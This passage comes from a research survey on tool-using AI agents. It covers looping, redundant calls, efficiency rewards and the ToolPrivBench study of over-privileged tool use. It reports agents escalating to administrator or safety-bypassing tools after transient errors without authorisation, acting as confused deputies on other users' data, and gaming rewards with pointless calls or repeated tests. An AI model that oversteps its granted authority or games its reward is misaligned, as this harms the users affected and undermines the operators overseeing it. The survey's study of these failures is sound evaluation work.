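But forgetting can't explain all the loops. Under compression, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that the agent could still see word for word, and another 32.1% repeated only calls that a summary had replaced. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction. It counts redoing a completed step as hallucination because it contradicts the agent's history, but puts errors from a history that no longer fits in the context in a separate group. Better summaries should help with forgotten calls, although the ones Chen and colleagues tried didn't help much. Even summaries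 with an explicit list of past actions left loop rates between 52% and 63%.

Larger models usually loop less. In *TIDE*, the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct had a Loop Ratio of 32.0% in a game about crossing a frozen lake, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at or below 0.2% in all five test environments. But strong models can still repeat themselves. Chen and colleagues found at least one loop in 21.3% of CodeGym tasks for the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, even with its full history. The two papers' figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests differ and a single repeat makes a whole run count towards the loop rate but barely changes the Loop Ratio of a long run.

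### Do loops cause failure?

Runs with loops fail more often. Across six Qwen and Gemini models working from compressed histories, Chen and colleagues found that an average of 59.5% of looping runs failed, compared with 33.4% of loop-free runs. The gap ranged from 17 percentage points for Qwen3-8B to 36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Looping runs also took more actions. On average, Qwen3-8B's looping runs contained 6.5 looping actions and took 10.5 more actions in total than its loop-free runs.

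Yu and colleagues found an even larger difference with Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of allowed actions without writing out its reasoning. In MapReader, a text game about finding things with a map, Jev solved all 36 tasks in which it didn't repeat itself and only three of the 64 in which it did.

A hard task can cause both looping and failure, so these comparisons don't show that loops cause failure. Seah and colleagues had a language model scan the runs of their two agents, and it flagged repetitive actions much more often on hard tasks. Run length also matters, because an agent that succeeds quickly has fewer chances to repeat itself. In the compressed Qwen3-8B runs, looping actions made up 4% of the first five steps and 43% of steps 16 to 20.

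Repeated calls are linked with failure even when they return something new, which is another reason for caution. When Qwen3-8B had its full history, the odds of failure were 1.62 times as high in runs with a loop as in runs without one. For repeats that returned a new result, the ratio was 2.00. Wasted effort can't explain that second figure, because those calls brought new information. Task difficulty or run length probably accounts for some of both figures.

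Blocking repeated calls is a better test of whether they cause failure. Chen and colleagues added a blocker that stopped any repeated call from running and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of tasks in which a looping call ran fell from 57.3% to 5.7%. But the agent still proposed repeats in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without the blocker, and its success rate was 25.3%, compared with 25.1%. A test of 300 tasks could miss an effect of a few points, but running the repeated calls was clearly not the main reason this agent failed. The blocker also didn't save much, because the agent still used tokens to write each blocked call.

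The researchers then trained the agent not to propose the repeats. They paired each looping call with the first later call that broke the loop, and trained the model to prefer the later one. A program can find these pairs without human labeling. Training on 8,000 pairs cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate from 57.3% to 6.1% and its average run from 15 steps to fewer than five. The success rate stayed about the same, at 25.9%.

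The trained agent submitted answers much earlier, which could mean that it gave up sooner, but this doesn't seem to have hurt it. On the 164 tasks that it answered within four steps on average, both versions solved 30.1% of runs. The trained agent needed 2.7 steps and the original needed 13, so most of the original's extra steps were wasted.

Success did rise for two larger models, from 45.1% to 52.3% for Qwen3-14B and from 37.7% to 44.8% for Qwen3-32B. The training also changed when the agents stopped and which actions they preferred, so fewer loops may not fully explain the gains. A version of the 8B model trained on a wider mix of tasks looped less in each of four other environments, but its success rose slightly in two and fell slightly in two.

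Yu and colleagues found clearer evidence that loops can cause failure. One simple control made Jev take its next-best choice when it was about to repeat an action too often. This cut excess repeats on MapReader from 5,462 to 42 and raised success from 39% to 62%. LoopRoute gave control to a larger language model for up to two actions, then returned it to Jev. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the larger model, LoopRoute allowed 282 excess repeats, more than the simple control, but reached 97% success. Preventing repetition evidently helps only when the agent has a good alternative.

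A low loop rate doesn't by itself show that an agent performs well. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, a higher learning rate reduced loops to 0.7%, but the agent stopped after 1.6 steps on average and solved only 19.3% of tasks. *TIDE* concludes that a low loop rate is necessary but not sufficient for good performance. "Necessary" seems too strong, since Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 77% of one set of block-stacking puzzles with a Loop Ratio of 28.5%.

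### What exact rules miss

A rule that flags only calls with identical arguments will miss a reworded repeat. An agent that searches for "refund policy" and then for "policy on refunds" may get the same page twice without being flagged. Irrelevant differences in results can also hide repetition. If find_order included the time of the lookup in its reply, DeLoop would never detect a repeated lookup.

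Chen and colleagues also counted near-duplicates, which are calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments, or with different arguments that returned the same result. These made up 34% of the compressed agent's actions, compared with 25% for exact loops. But with the full history, runs containing near-duplicates were more likely to succeed than runs without them. A looser rule that flagged every near-duplicate would therefore catch a lot of ordinary exploration.

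Rules that check only consecutive calls also miss longer cycles. In a household simulation, Jev had to cool a tomato and put it in the microwave. It put the tomato in without cooling it, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. LoopRoute counted how often Jev had examined the microwave in the same state and intercepted the third attempt. Only the last two of those attempts were consecutive, so a rule that requires three identical calls in a row would not yet have triggered. The larger model took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task at step 34. On its own, Jev reached the 100-step limit without finishing.

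Comparing the agent's reasoning between steps can reveal some loops that rules about calls miss, but small changes in wording can still hide a repeat. For example, "The refund tool timed out, so try it again" and "The refund tool timed out, so try it once more" share eight of 11 distinct words, a similarity of 73%, which is just below Seah and colleagues' threshold.

A trained classifier can look for less exact patterns. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, trained a small language model to recognise when an agent is stuck from its last few actions and the reasoning behind them. The classifier was meant to catch exact repeats, equivalent actions and switching back and forth. Larger models labelled the training examples repeatedly, and the researchers kept only those that received mostly the same label each time. This reduced labelling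 errors but also excluded borderline cases, which are the hardest to judge. The classifier doesn't see the screen, so it can't directly check whether an action changed anything.

Wei and colleagues also found that a sizeable share of failed runs ended with the agent declaring the task done. Such an agent may have drifted from the user's goal through a series of plausible, varied actions, which no loop detector would catch.

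### What exact rules flag wrongly

A rule that ignores the results of actions can wrongly flag an agent as stuck when it is making progress. Seah and colleagues illustrate their measure with an agent that sent the command "HEAD NORTH" three times in a row. The measure treats these commands the same whether the agent stayed in place or reached somewhere new each time.

Comparing results solves that problem but can still flag legitimate retries. During an outage, a sensible agent gets the same error on each retry. DeLoop would flag its second attempt. If the agent itself made the three attempts that AWS's toolkit allows by default, and all three failed with the same error, OpenHands's rule would trigger on the third. These rules would need call times to distinguish an agent that waits longer after each failure from one that retries immediately.

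Chen and colleagues assume that an identical result adds no new information. This is reasonable when only the agent can change the environment, but it can be wrong when the agent is polling a live payment system. Suppose find_order shows no refund ten seconds after a timeout and still shows none an hour later. The second result is much better evidence that the refund failed. For polling, a minimum interval and a deadline make more sense than a limit on identical results.

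LoopRoute has a similar weakness because it compares only the parts of the state that the agent can observe. A bank may have processed the payment in the meantime without any change the agent can see.

### Responding to a detected loop

How sensitive a rule should be depends on what happens when it triggers. If it only marks a session for review, a false alarm takes a little of someone's time. Ending the run is much riskier. When Chen and colleagues stopped runs as soon as a detector judged the agent stuck, success fell from 25.1% to 21.7%, which suggests that some of those agents would have recovered.

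Reminding the agent that it is stuck has had mixed results. It didn't help in Chen and colleagues' tests, where the loop rate was 58.7% with reminders and 57.3% without them. In Guo and colleagues' genetic-analysis system, a prompt to stop calling tools and summarise the work ended 12 of 14 loops, and a cap of 200 calls per step stopped the other two. Eight of the 12 steps then succeeded. The prompt may have worked in this system because the agents had often finished the work and only needed to stop. In six other cases, the agent used up all 200 calls on a step whose output files were already complete.

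LoopRoute's handovers to a stronger model worked better than the same amount of help given at random. With GLM-5.3 as the stronger model, LoopRoute solved 99% of MapReader tasks, compared with 74% when the handovers were random. Yu and colleagues also tried intercepting an action on its second, third or fourth attempt. Waiting for the third attempt worked as well as intercepting the second and used fewer requests to the stronger model overall. Waiting for the fourth lowered success in all three environments, although the researchers used only 20 tasks in each.

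Detecting repeated actions is too late if the first mistake is irreversible. In a cooking game where some actions can ruin an ingredient, GPT-6-Astra solved all 100 tasks when it made every decision but only 83 when it shared control with Jev through LoopRoute. All 17 failures followed an irreversible action by Jev. Payments carry the same risk, because a detector that flags only the third issue_refund call will allow the second. The check therefore has to come before the first retry.

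## When is a tool call redundant?

An agent that looks up the same order twice in a row has probably wasted a call, but it has good reason to look up the order before retrying a payment. Evaluators may call a tool call redundant if it duplicates an earlier one, if it returns nothing new, or if the agent could have left it out without lowering its chance of success. Developers usually want to know whether the last of these is true, but it is the hardest to measure.

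### Calls that duplicate earlier ones

The simplest definition considers only the form of a call. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FinTrace*, tested 13 models on 800 financial questions, with access to 247 data tools. They count a call as a duplicate if an earlier call used the same tool with exactly the same arguments, and compute

$$\text{redundancy score} = 1 - \frac{\text{duplicate calls}}{\text{all calls}},$$

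so a higher score means less repetition. Run B scores 1 − 2/5 = 0.6, because its second find_order and its second issue_refund both count as duplicates. But if the first payment request never took effect, the second one paid the customer, and the run needed one of its two duplicates. Run C repeats nothing and scores 1.

All 13 models scored above 0.9, so the score does little to separate them. Qwen-3.5-9B, the lowest-ranked model overall, made no duplicate calls, but its F1 for tool choice against the reference was only 0.11. An agent that makes very few calls has little opportunity to repeat one.

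The redundancy score can also fall when an agent improves. After the researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-8B, on financial trajectories, it made five to seven calls per question instead of about two. Its F1 for choosing tools rose from 0.22 to at least 0.56, while its redundancy score fell from 0.96 to between 0.90 and 0.92. The researchers see this fall as a sign that the model had begun to use its tools properly. But with the extra calls, tool output often filled the model's context, and 16% of runs ended without an answer after the second stage of training, up from 10% after the first.

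Like the exact loop rules, this score misses calls that look different but return the same thing. *TraceLite* (2026) describes a coding agent that got the same list of code changes from two different commands. About 42% of observations in the analysed runs shared text with another observation in the same run, although sharing some text doesn't make a call useless. A program can catch more repeats by comparing meaning instead of exact wording. In *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026), this cut the average number of calls per question from 1.56 to 1.40 without reducing answer quality, but made the runs about 18% slower.

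### Calls that add no evidence

Kim and colleagues look at what the calls returned. Their system, TRACE, lists every call's tool, arguments and observation in an evidence bank, leaving out the agent's reasoning. Once the agent has given a correct answer, a model judge reads the answer and the bank and selects the smallest set of entries from which the answer follows. The efficiency score is the share of the bank's entries that are in this set, which was 3/5 for run B earlier.

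Of run B's five entries, a judge would probably keep one find_order, check_policy and the successful issue_refund. The score would then be 0.6, the same as from the duplicate count, although the duplicate count treats the payment retry as waste and TRACE treats the attempt that timed out as waste. Selecting a set of entries also avoids an error that can occur when calls are judged one at a time. Both find_order calls could be marked redundant because the agent could have left out either one, even though it needed one of them.

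This test is stricter than asking whether a call returned anything new. A search that rules out a wrong answer returns new information, but the right answer may not depend on it. Some evaluators combine the two tests. *ET-Agent* (2026) instructs its model judge to treat a call as redundant if its result repeats earlier content, goes unused in later reasoning or doesn't contribute to the final answer.

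An evaluator's definition of redundancy affects which runs stand out. In *CARE-PO* (2026), a model judge labelled every call that an agent could have deleted or merged with a neighbouring call. Of the 183 runs with at least one such call, 91% contained calls that returned nothing new and relevant, and 63% contained repeated calls. The runs with repeats ended in errors more often (68%, compared with 42%). A program that only counted repeats would miss a lot of waste, but it would find the runs that were more likely to fail.

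To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues inserted unnecessary steps into correct trajectories and measured how often the judge classified a step correctly. GPT-4.1 classified 94% of steps correctly with the evidence bank and 81% without it. The bank raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 56% to 70%. On a second dataset, the judge had to count the unnecessary steps in each run exactly. The bank changed the accuracy of the four larger models by less than two percentage points on this task, but it still helped Llama-3.1-8B a lot.

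Planted steps are probably easier to spot than the ones agents produce on their own. When four judges assessed the real runs in which Llama-3.1-8B succeeded, the judges' average efficiency scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.74. Failed runs get no efficiency score, although they are often the most wasteful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE also doesn't search for a shorter route. An agent that needed ten lookups can score 1 even if a single call to a better tool would have been enough.

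### Calls that make no difference to success

Whether the agent could have left a call out is a counterfactual question. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, approach it through the marginal tool utility of call $i$, which is the change in the probability of success that comes with the call:

$$\Delta_i = P(\text{success} \mid \text{calls } 1,\ldots,i) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{calls } 1,\ldots,i-1).$$

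Tool efficiency is the share of calls for which $\Delta_i$ is positive.

An evaluator can estimate these probabilities by restarting the agent many times from just before the call and from just after it. To find out whether the agent could do without the call, the evaluator also has to block it. Otherwise, an agent restarted just before check_policy in run A would probably call check_policy next anyway. Its chance of success would be about the same from either starting point, and $\Delta_i$ would be close to zero even if the refund depended on the lookup.

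Iskandar and Gamez used a cheaper method, showing GPT-5.4 the run before and after each call and asking whether the call had clearly made a correct result more likely. The model therefore judged only whether each call's utility was positive, which grouped calls that changed nothing with calls that did harm.

The method was tested on 25 tasks that involved repairing faults in production software. The available sources were system logs, the developers' chat messages and a tracker for tickets and specifications. Two agents, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, attempted each task once with all three sources, once with only the logs and once with none, for 150 runs in total.

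| | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved with all sources | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Tasks solved with logs only | 9 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Tasks solved with no sources | 6 of 25 | 5 of 25 |
| Mean tool efficiency with all sources | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Mean tool efficiency with logs only | 0.72 | 0.59 |

With all sources available, the judge rated 52 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 79 log queries as useful, but only 7 of its 49 chat queries and 23 of its 76 ticket queries. Gemini's calls showed the same pattern. The task results fit these ratings, since the agents solved no fewer tasks without the chat and tickets but somewhat fewer without the logs. This evidence is weak because a difference of three or four tasks out of 25 could easily be chance, although Iskandar and Gamez report that a second run of each set gave consistent results.

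The large rise in tool efficiency came from removing two sources that mostly produced useless calls. The agents didn't get better at searching the logs, since the share of log queries that the judge rated as useful hardly changed, going from 66% to 67% for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 55% to 53% for Gemini.

Removing a whole tool tests the judge's overall rating of that tool, not its labels for individual calls. Iskandar and Gamez also use only the sign of each call's utility, and consider a tool useful if more of its calls have positive utility than not. This ignores how much each call helped, so a log search that came back empty nine times and found the fault on the tenth would count as useless. They removed only tools that read information, because an agent without its editing tools probably couldn't have finished the tasks. The method therefore hasn't been shown to work on calls such as issue_refund.

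The definitions agree on only some of the calls in run B:

| Call in run B | Duplicates an earlier call? | Needed as evidence? | Could the agent have left it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| find_order | No | Yes | Only if it made the second lookup |
| find_order (same result) | Yes | No | Yes |
| check_policy | No | Yes | Not if eligibility was in doubt |
| issue_refund (times out) | No | No | Yes, unless this call paid the customer |
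| issue_refund (succeeds) | Yes | Yes | Only if the earlier call paid the customer |

Only the second find_order call is redundant under every definition. Whether either payment call is redundant under the counterfactual definition depends on which request moved the money, and the agent's log doesn't record that.

### What redundancy costs coding agents

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of redundancy in 1,200 runs of two coding agents on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic's Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and could send subagents running on the cheaper Haiku 4.5 to explore the code. Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple open-source agent that works through shell commands, attempted each task with three different models.

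Their detectors look for three kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Rule |
|---|---|
| Subsumed retrieval | The agent reads at least five lines of code that one earlier read had already returned in full |
| Similar scripts | The agent writes a new script of at least five lines whose Jaccard similarity to an earlier one, compared line by line, is at least 0.60 |
| Repeated tests | The agent runs the same test again without having changed its repair; every run of the test except the last counts |

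The researchers calculated the cost of a flagged call by pricing its reasoning, command and output, including the cost of carrying that text into later requests.

| Configuration | Tasks affected | Subsumed retrieval | Similar scripts | Repeated tests | Total share of task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 79.00% | 5.01% | 1.02% | 0.83% | 6.86% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Sonnet 4.6 | 97.33% | 8.42% | 9.57% | 3.17% | 21.16% |
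| Mini-SWE-Agent, MiniMax-M3 | 98.00% | 7.88% | 8.85% | 5.39% | 22.12% |
| Mini-SWE-Agent, Qwen-3.5 Plus | 96.67% | 11.41% | 7.91% | 3.43% | 22.75% |

These agents solved between 66% and 77% of the tasks, so redundancy is common even in capable agents, which is consistent with AgentLens's waste signals. The surrounding program seems to affect redundancy more than the model does. With the same main model, redundancy's share of the cost was three times as large in Mini-SWE-Agent as in Claude Code.

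The causes of subsumed retrievals differ between agents. Half of Claude Code's happened because a subagent had read the code but passed on only a summary, so the main agent had to read it again. Mini-SWE-Agent has no subagents, but its shell commands give little feedback. It often printed a file without line numbers, then reread part of it to find the exact place to edit. After an edit, it might read the code again to check whether the change had worked. With MiniMax-M3, which had the longest runs, more than half of the subsumed retrievals came at least ten steps after the first read, often during long debugging loops.

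Claude Code is under standing instructions not to create files unless it has to, so it wrote mostly short scripts that disappeared after use, and sometimes had to write them again. Mini-SWE-Agent also left near-copies on disk. In one run it wrote patch.py, patch2.py and patch3.py, which differed only in the text they replaced.

Agents repeated tests when they didn't know how a project's tests worked, when they had cut off the output they needed, or when they couldn't decide what to do next. Claude Code made eight failed attempts to start the same Django test before it found the project's own test program. In another Django task, Mini-SWE-Agent had a working fix, but one outdated test still expected the old behaviour. The agent couldn't decide whether it was allowed to change that test, so it ran one group of tests 22 times and a single test 18 times until it reached its step limit and failed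 the task.

Hu and colleagues then tried three remedies on 300 new tasks, 200 from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from the harder SWE-bench Pro. The four configurations and two task sets give eight settings. The table counts only changes that exceeded the normal variation between runs:

| Remedy | Settings with lower cost | Settings with higher cost | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGraph, a tool that finds code by its structure | 0 | 4 | +28.14% |
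| Rules that the agent's own model derived from past runs | 3 | 0 | −22.32% |
| Seven general rules written by the researchers | 6 | 0 | −41.73% |

Counting redundant calls can mislead. Adding CodeGraph to Claude Code cut subsumed retrievals by 84% on one task set and 76% on the other, but average costs rose by 8% and 12%. Each CodeGraph query returned 8 to 17 times as much text as an ordinary read. Claude Code also stopped using its subagents, which moved their work to a model whose tokens cost three times as much. Mini-SWE-Agent with MiniMax-M3 read files as before and made CodeGraph queries as well.

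The rules the models derived were often too specific, covering details such as how to handle unusual characters in a shell command. Producing them also cost money. With that cost spread over the 300 new tasks, only one clear saving remained and two settings became clearly more expensive. An agent that handled thousands of tasks would recover the cost more easily.

The researchers' own rules required agents to say what they expected to find before reading code, to revise a script instead of writing another, and to rerun a test only after a change or new evidence. Success rates changed little, with one clear loss of 1.5 percentage points. The largest cost saving, 42%, was about twice the share that the detectors had attributed to redundancy in that configuration. Each avoided call also saves resending the whole history to the model. The rules probably reduced other waste too, since one required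 agents to break out of unproductive loops.

### Useful redundancy

Some of the calls these detectors flagged were useful. In one run, Mini-SWE-Agent tried to change a function with a shell command that failed without an error message. It read the function again, saw that nothing had changed and made the edit another way. The detector flagged the second read because an earlier one had already returned the same lines. If the first edit had worked, the lines would have been different and the detector probably wouldn't have flagged the read. Hu and colleagues also describe some repeated tests as locally reasonable, because the agent needed the missing output to choose its next step.

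A check can be worthwhile even if it rarely finds anything. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order again just before it pays, in case a colleague has already refunded the customer. If a lookup costs one cent and a double refund costs $50, the check is worth making if the chance of an earlier refund is above 1 in 5,000. If the chance is 1%, over 1,000 sessions the agent spends $10 on lookups and avoids about ten double refunds, saving about $500. In the other roughly 990 sessions, the lookup duplicates an earlier call, returns nothing new and doesn't change the result, so a reviewer who saw only one of those sessions could call it redundant under any of the definitions.

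The counterfactual definition still works if the evaluator averages the chance of success over all the sessions in which the agent might make the check. Judging a single run after it has ended well doesn't work, which is another reason to assess calls by what the agent could have known at the time. Repeating a check is most justified just before an irreversible action.

Rules about duplicates can exempt such checks. *ProcCtrlBench* (2026) doesn't count a repeated step as a duplicate if the agent is validating a change, running a command whose output varies over time or deliberately processing a batch. Its separate category of "dead steps", whose results don't influence anything later, is more likely to include useful checks by mistake, because a check that finds no problem may leave no visible trace in the agent's later actions.

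Mistakes in these definitions matter more when developers use them as rewards in training. *ASTRA* (2026) trains agents on jobs made up of several subtasks. If a job has $n$ subtasks and the agent solves $\hat n$ of them with $c$ calls, its recall is $\hat n/n$ and its precision is $\hat n/c$. When the researchers rewarded only recall, the number of turns exploded. When they rewarded only precision, turns dropped sharply, since an agent that solves one subtask with one call already gets full marks. Training collapsed in both cases. It remained stable when they combined the two measures as

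$$F_1 = \frac{2\hat n}{n + c}.$$

Even this reward can discourage verification. Suppose a developer lists only two subtasks for the refund agent, finding the order and issuing the refund. An agent that makes only these two calls earns 1, while run A, which also checks the policy, earns 4/5. If the developer adds the policy check as a third subtask, run A earns 1 and the agent that skips it earns 4/5. The agent still loses reward for making any check the developer forgets to list.

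An agent can make fewer tool calls without becoming less accurate. In *ToolSciVer* (2026), a model used tools to check scientific claims against evidence such as charts. A reward for efficiency cut its average from 1.05 calls per claim to 0.74, and accuracy rose by four to five percentage points on two test sets. The stakes are higher when an agent makes payments, because skipping a lookup can do harm that slightly better average accuracy wouldn't make up for.

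Developers can leave room for checks by penalising only calls beyond a budget. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) uses the penalty

$$-\alpha \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; c - B)}{B},$$

where $c$ is again the number of calls, $B$ is a budget based on the number of calls in the reference, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With a budget of four calls, the refund agent could follow run A's path and look up the order once more at no penalty. A fifth call would cost it $\alpha/4$. The penalty depends only on the number of calls, though, so the agent could just as well spend its spare call on something useless.

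Rewarding extra calls can encourage redundant ones. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small penalty for coding agents that stop before making a minimum number of calls. This discourages agents from giving up early, but they can reach the minimum by making unnecessary calls. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) warns that if a model judge rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest code, an agent can run the same test several times without fixing anything. The researchers therefore added coded checks that penalise consecutive repetition and commands that do nothing.

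Developers can test whether a check is useful by creating the problem it should catch. For the refund agent, they could record a colleague's refund between the first find_order call and the payment. An agent that looked up the order again could then stop, but one that had learned to avoid every repeated lookup would pay the customer a second time.

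## How is unnecessary privilege escalation recognised in a trajectory?

Run C would pass most of the checks for retries and redundant calls, which don't test whether a tool is too powerful for the job. To judge the call to admin_refund, an evaluator has to know how much power each tool gives, how much the task needed and how much someone had approved.

### Privilege, least privilege and the confused deputy

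A privilege is permission to act on a resource, such as reading one order or refunding any account. One privilege is broader than another if it covers everything the other covers and more. The principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, is harder to follow with agents than with ordinary software. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that agents are valuable because they are flexible, so developers are tempted to give them many tools and broad credentials from the start. Microsoft (2026) adds that agents chain actions across systems without any one person approving each step.

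Security engineers distinguish vertical escalation, to an administrator's powers, from horizontal escalation, to another user's resources (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*). Run C is an example of vertical escalation. The airline agent that put Alice's bag on Bob's reservation escalated horizontally. It used the same tool that it would have used for Alice's own booking, so a detector that only ranks tools by power would miss the escalation.

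That agent was also a confused deputy, a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Alice had no right to change Bob's booking, but the agent did. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) traces such failures to software that treats naming a resource as having authority over it. Alice gave a reservation number, and the agent asked for nothing more. The agent frameworks the paper audits let developers control which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether each call is authorised.

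### When escalation is a fault

Whether an escalation is a fault depends on whether the task needed it and whether anyone authorised it:

| | Authorised | Not authorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | issue_refund can't pay on very old orders, so a manager approves admin_refund | The order is too old for issue_refund, and the agent uses admin_refund without asking |
| **Not needed** | The agent may use either refund tool and picks admin_refund | admin_refund requires approval, and the agent uses it after a timeout |

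Only the top-left case is sound. Run C belongs at the bottom right if the company requires approval, and at the bottom left if the agent's standing permissions cover both tools.

Both cases on the right cross a boundary without permission. An evaluator can detect them with a rule against unapproved use of admin_refund, even without knowing what the task needed. When the task needs more privileges, the agent should ask for them or stop.

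Unnecessary privilege escalation is harder to detect when the agent breaks no explicit rule. The evaluator then has to show that a narrower tool would have worked.

### What a detector needs to know

A detector needs four pieces of information, and ordinary logs often lack some of them:

| Information | In run C | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege level of each tool | issue_refund reaches one order, admin_refund every account | The two tools look equivalent |
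| Scope granted for the task | Refund this order, up to its price | Approved and unapproved calls look the same |
| Identity used | Administrator account | The log shows a payment but not whose authority made it |
| Narrower options remaining | issue_refund, which had only timed out | Needed and unnecessary escalations look the same |

A reviewer needs a record of what the user or the company asked for, because the agent's technical permissions don't show the limits of the task. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets an app act on a user's account within permissions called scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a scope can allow an agent to make transfers but can't express "transfer $100 to Bob". The server therefore treats every transfer under that scope as equally legitimate.

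*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* applies least privilege to the tools an agent can see, the tool it chooses at each step, the arguments it supplies, the data it receives and the authority it passes to any subagent. An agent could correctly choose issue_refund but request too large an amount, or look up one order and receive the customer's full card details.

The narrower options change during the run, so the detector has to interpret error messages. The agent can still use issue_refund after a timeout, but not after a message that the order is too old. "Permission denied" also rules it out for the moment, but it means the agent has reached a boundary and should not try a broader tool without asking.

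### The definition behind ToolPrivBench

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, turn the idea of remaining options into a formal test. Let $p(t)$ be the privilege level of tool $t$, and let $\mathcal{S}(x)$ be the tools that could each complete task $x$. At step $i$, $\mathcal{U}_i(x)$ contains the members of $\mathcal{S}(x)$ that nothing has yet ruled out. Choosing a tool $t_h$ is over-privileged if its level is higher than that of the least privileged tool still available:

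$$p(t_h) > \min_{t \in \mathcal{U}_i(x)} p(t).$$

By the fourth call of run C, the agent only had to make the payment, which issue_refund and admin_refund could both do. The timeout didn't show whether issue_refund could make the payment, so both tools were still in $\mathcal{U}_4$. Since issue_refund has the lower privilege level, the call to admin_refund was over-privileged. If issue_refund had returned an error saying the order was too old, only admin_refund would have remained in $\mathcal{U}_4$, and the same call would not have been over-privileged. The call would still have needed authorisation, which the definition doesn't cover.

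ToolPrivBench is a benchmark built around this definition, with 544 scenarios in eight areas of work, such as databases, healthcare and running computer infrastructure. Each scenario gives the agent a task and six tools, three narrow and three broad, any of which could complete the task alone. Two language models checked that every tool was sufficient, and human reviewers then discarded scenarios where a narrow tool couldn't complete the task or the difference in privilege was unclear.

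Each narrow tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection, the first time the agent calls it, and works after that. The broad tools work immediately. The agent has five turns, enough to retry a narrow tool or try the others. The errors never mention permissions, and the tool descriptions avoid words such as "dangerous" or "recommended", so the agent has to infer the privilege levels from what each tool does.

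The main measure is the over-privileged tool use rate, the share of scenarios in which the agent uses a broad tool while a narrow one is still available. The other measure, pre-escalation exploration depth, is the number of different narrow tools the agent tries before its first broad one. A depth of 0 means the agent used a broad tool without trying a narrow one first.

The benchmark's count is more lenient than the definition, because it treats a narrow tool as available only until the agent has tried it. An agent that tried all three narrow tools once and then escalated would not count as over-privileged, even though each would have worked on a second attempt. Run C would not count either, because the agent had already tried its only narrow refund tool. A detector for real logs should therefore check why each tool failed as well as which tools the agent tried.

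### How often agents choose too much power

Six of the 11 models that Yang and colleagues tested were over-privileged in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small model Qwen3-8B. The three models below 10% were Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The breakdown by type of risk implies that Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest rate, about 2.6%. Newer models have replaced several of these, so the pattern is more useful than the exact rates.

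The benchmark divides excess privilege into five types:

| Type | Example for a refund agent | Rate, Qwen3.5-397B | Rate, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority escalation | Using an administrator's refund tool | 42.4% | 14.4% |
| Safety bypass | Using a tool that skips the eligibility check | 45.7% | 5.2% |
| Data over-exposure | Exporting a customer's whole file to read one price | 31.3% | 10.1% |
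| Temporal persistence | Raising a refund limit permanently to make one payment | 27.5% | 16.5% |
| Scope expansion | Reprocessing every open refund to fix one | 13.1% | 2.0% |

Scope expansion was the least common type for nine of the 11 models. A reviewer who searched only for administrator tools would miss most of GPT-5.2's 53 over-privileged runs, because only about 20 of them were authority escalation.

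### From a failed call to a broader tool

Failed calls make escalation much more likely. In 48 of its 53 over-privileged runs, GPT-5.2 escalated after narrow tools had failed. It had tried one narrow tool in 13 of those runs and two in 35. In the other five, it went straight to a broad tool.

The raw counts understate this trend, because runs that escalate or succeed early never reach the later stages. Of the 544 runs, 0.9% started with a broad tool. At most 526 runs tried two narrow tools without escalating, and at least 6.7% of those then escalated. The risk was therefore at least seven times as high after two failed tools as at the start.

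Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures make an agent less confident in narrow tools. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly. The agent's instructions also said that it could retry or try other tools after a failure, and an agent that has already switched tools twice may be more inclined to switch than to retry.

In one run, Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The ordinary enrolment tool returned an error with a message that the service was briefly unreachable and an instruction to retry. Instead of retrying, the agent used an administrator's tool that forced the enrolment through and bypassed the usual constraints. The student had met the prerequisites, so the result was correct, as in run C.

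A program can therefore look for unnecessary escalation in the first call after an error, flagging any switch to a higher-privilege tool or a different identity. This check would catch run C and the enrolment, but it would miss agents that start with a broad tool. Such agents probably account for more of the problem in real use than in ToolPrivBench, where every narrow tool fails at first.

### Prompting and training

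Telling agents to prefer the least privileged tool, and to retry at the same privilege level before escalating, made them use over-privileged tools less often. But the effect weakened once narrow tools began to fail.

General safety training didn't reliably help either. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, Ministral-8B's score fell from 67.4% to 10.5%, but its rate of over-privileged tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less harmful, yet its over-privileged use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, since enrolling a student is a harmless request and the method teaches agents to refuse harmful ones.

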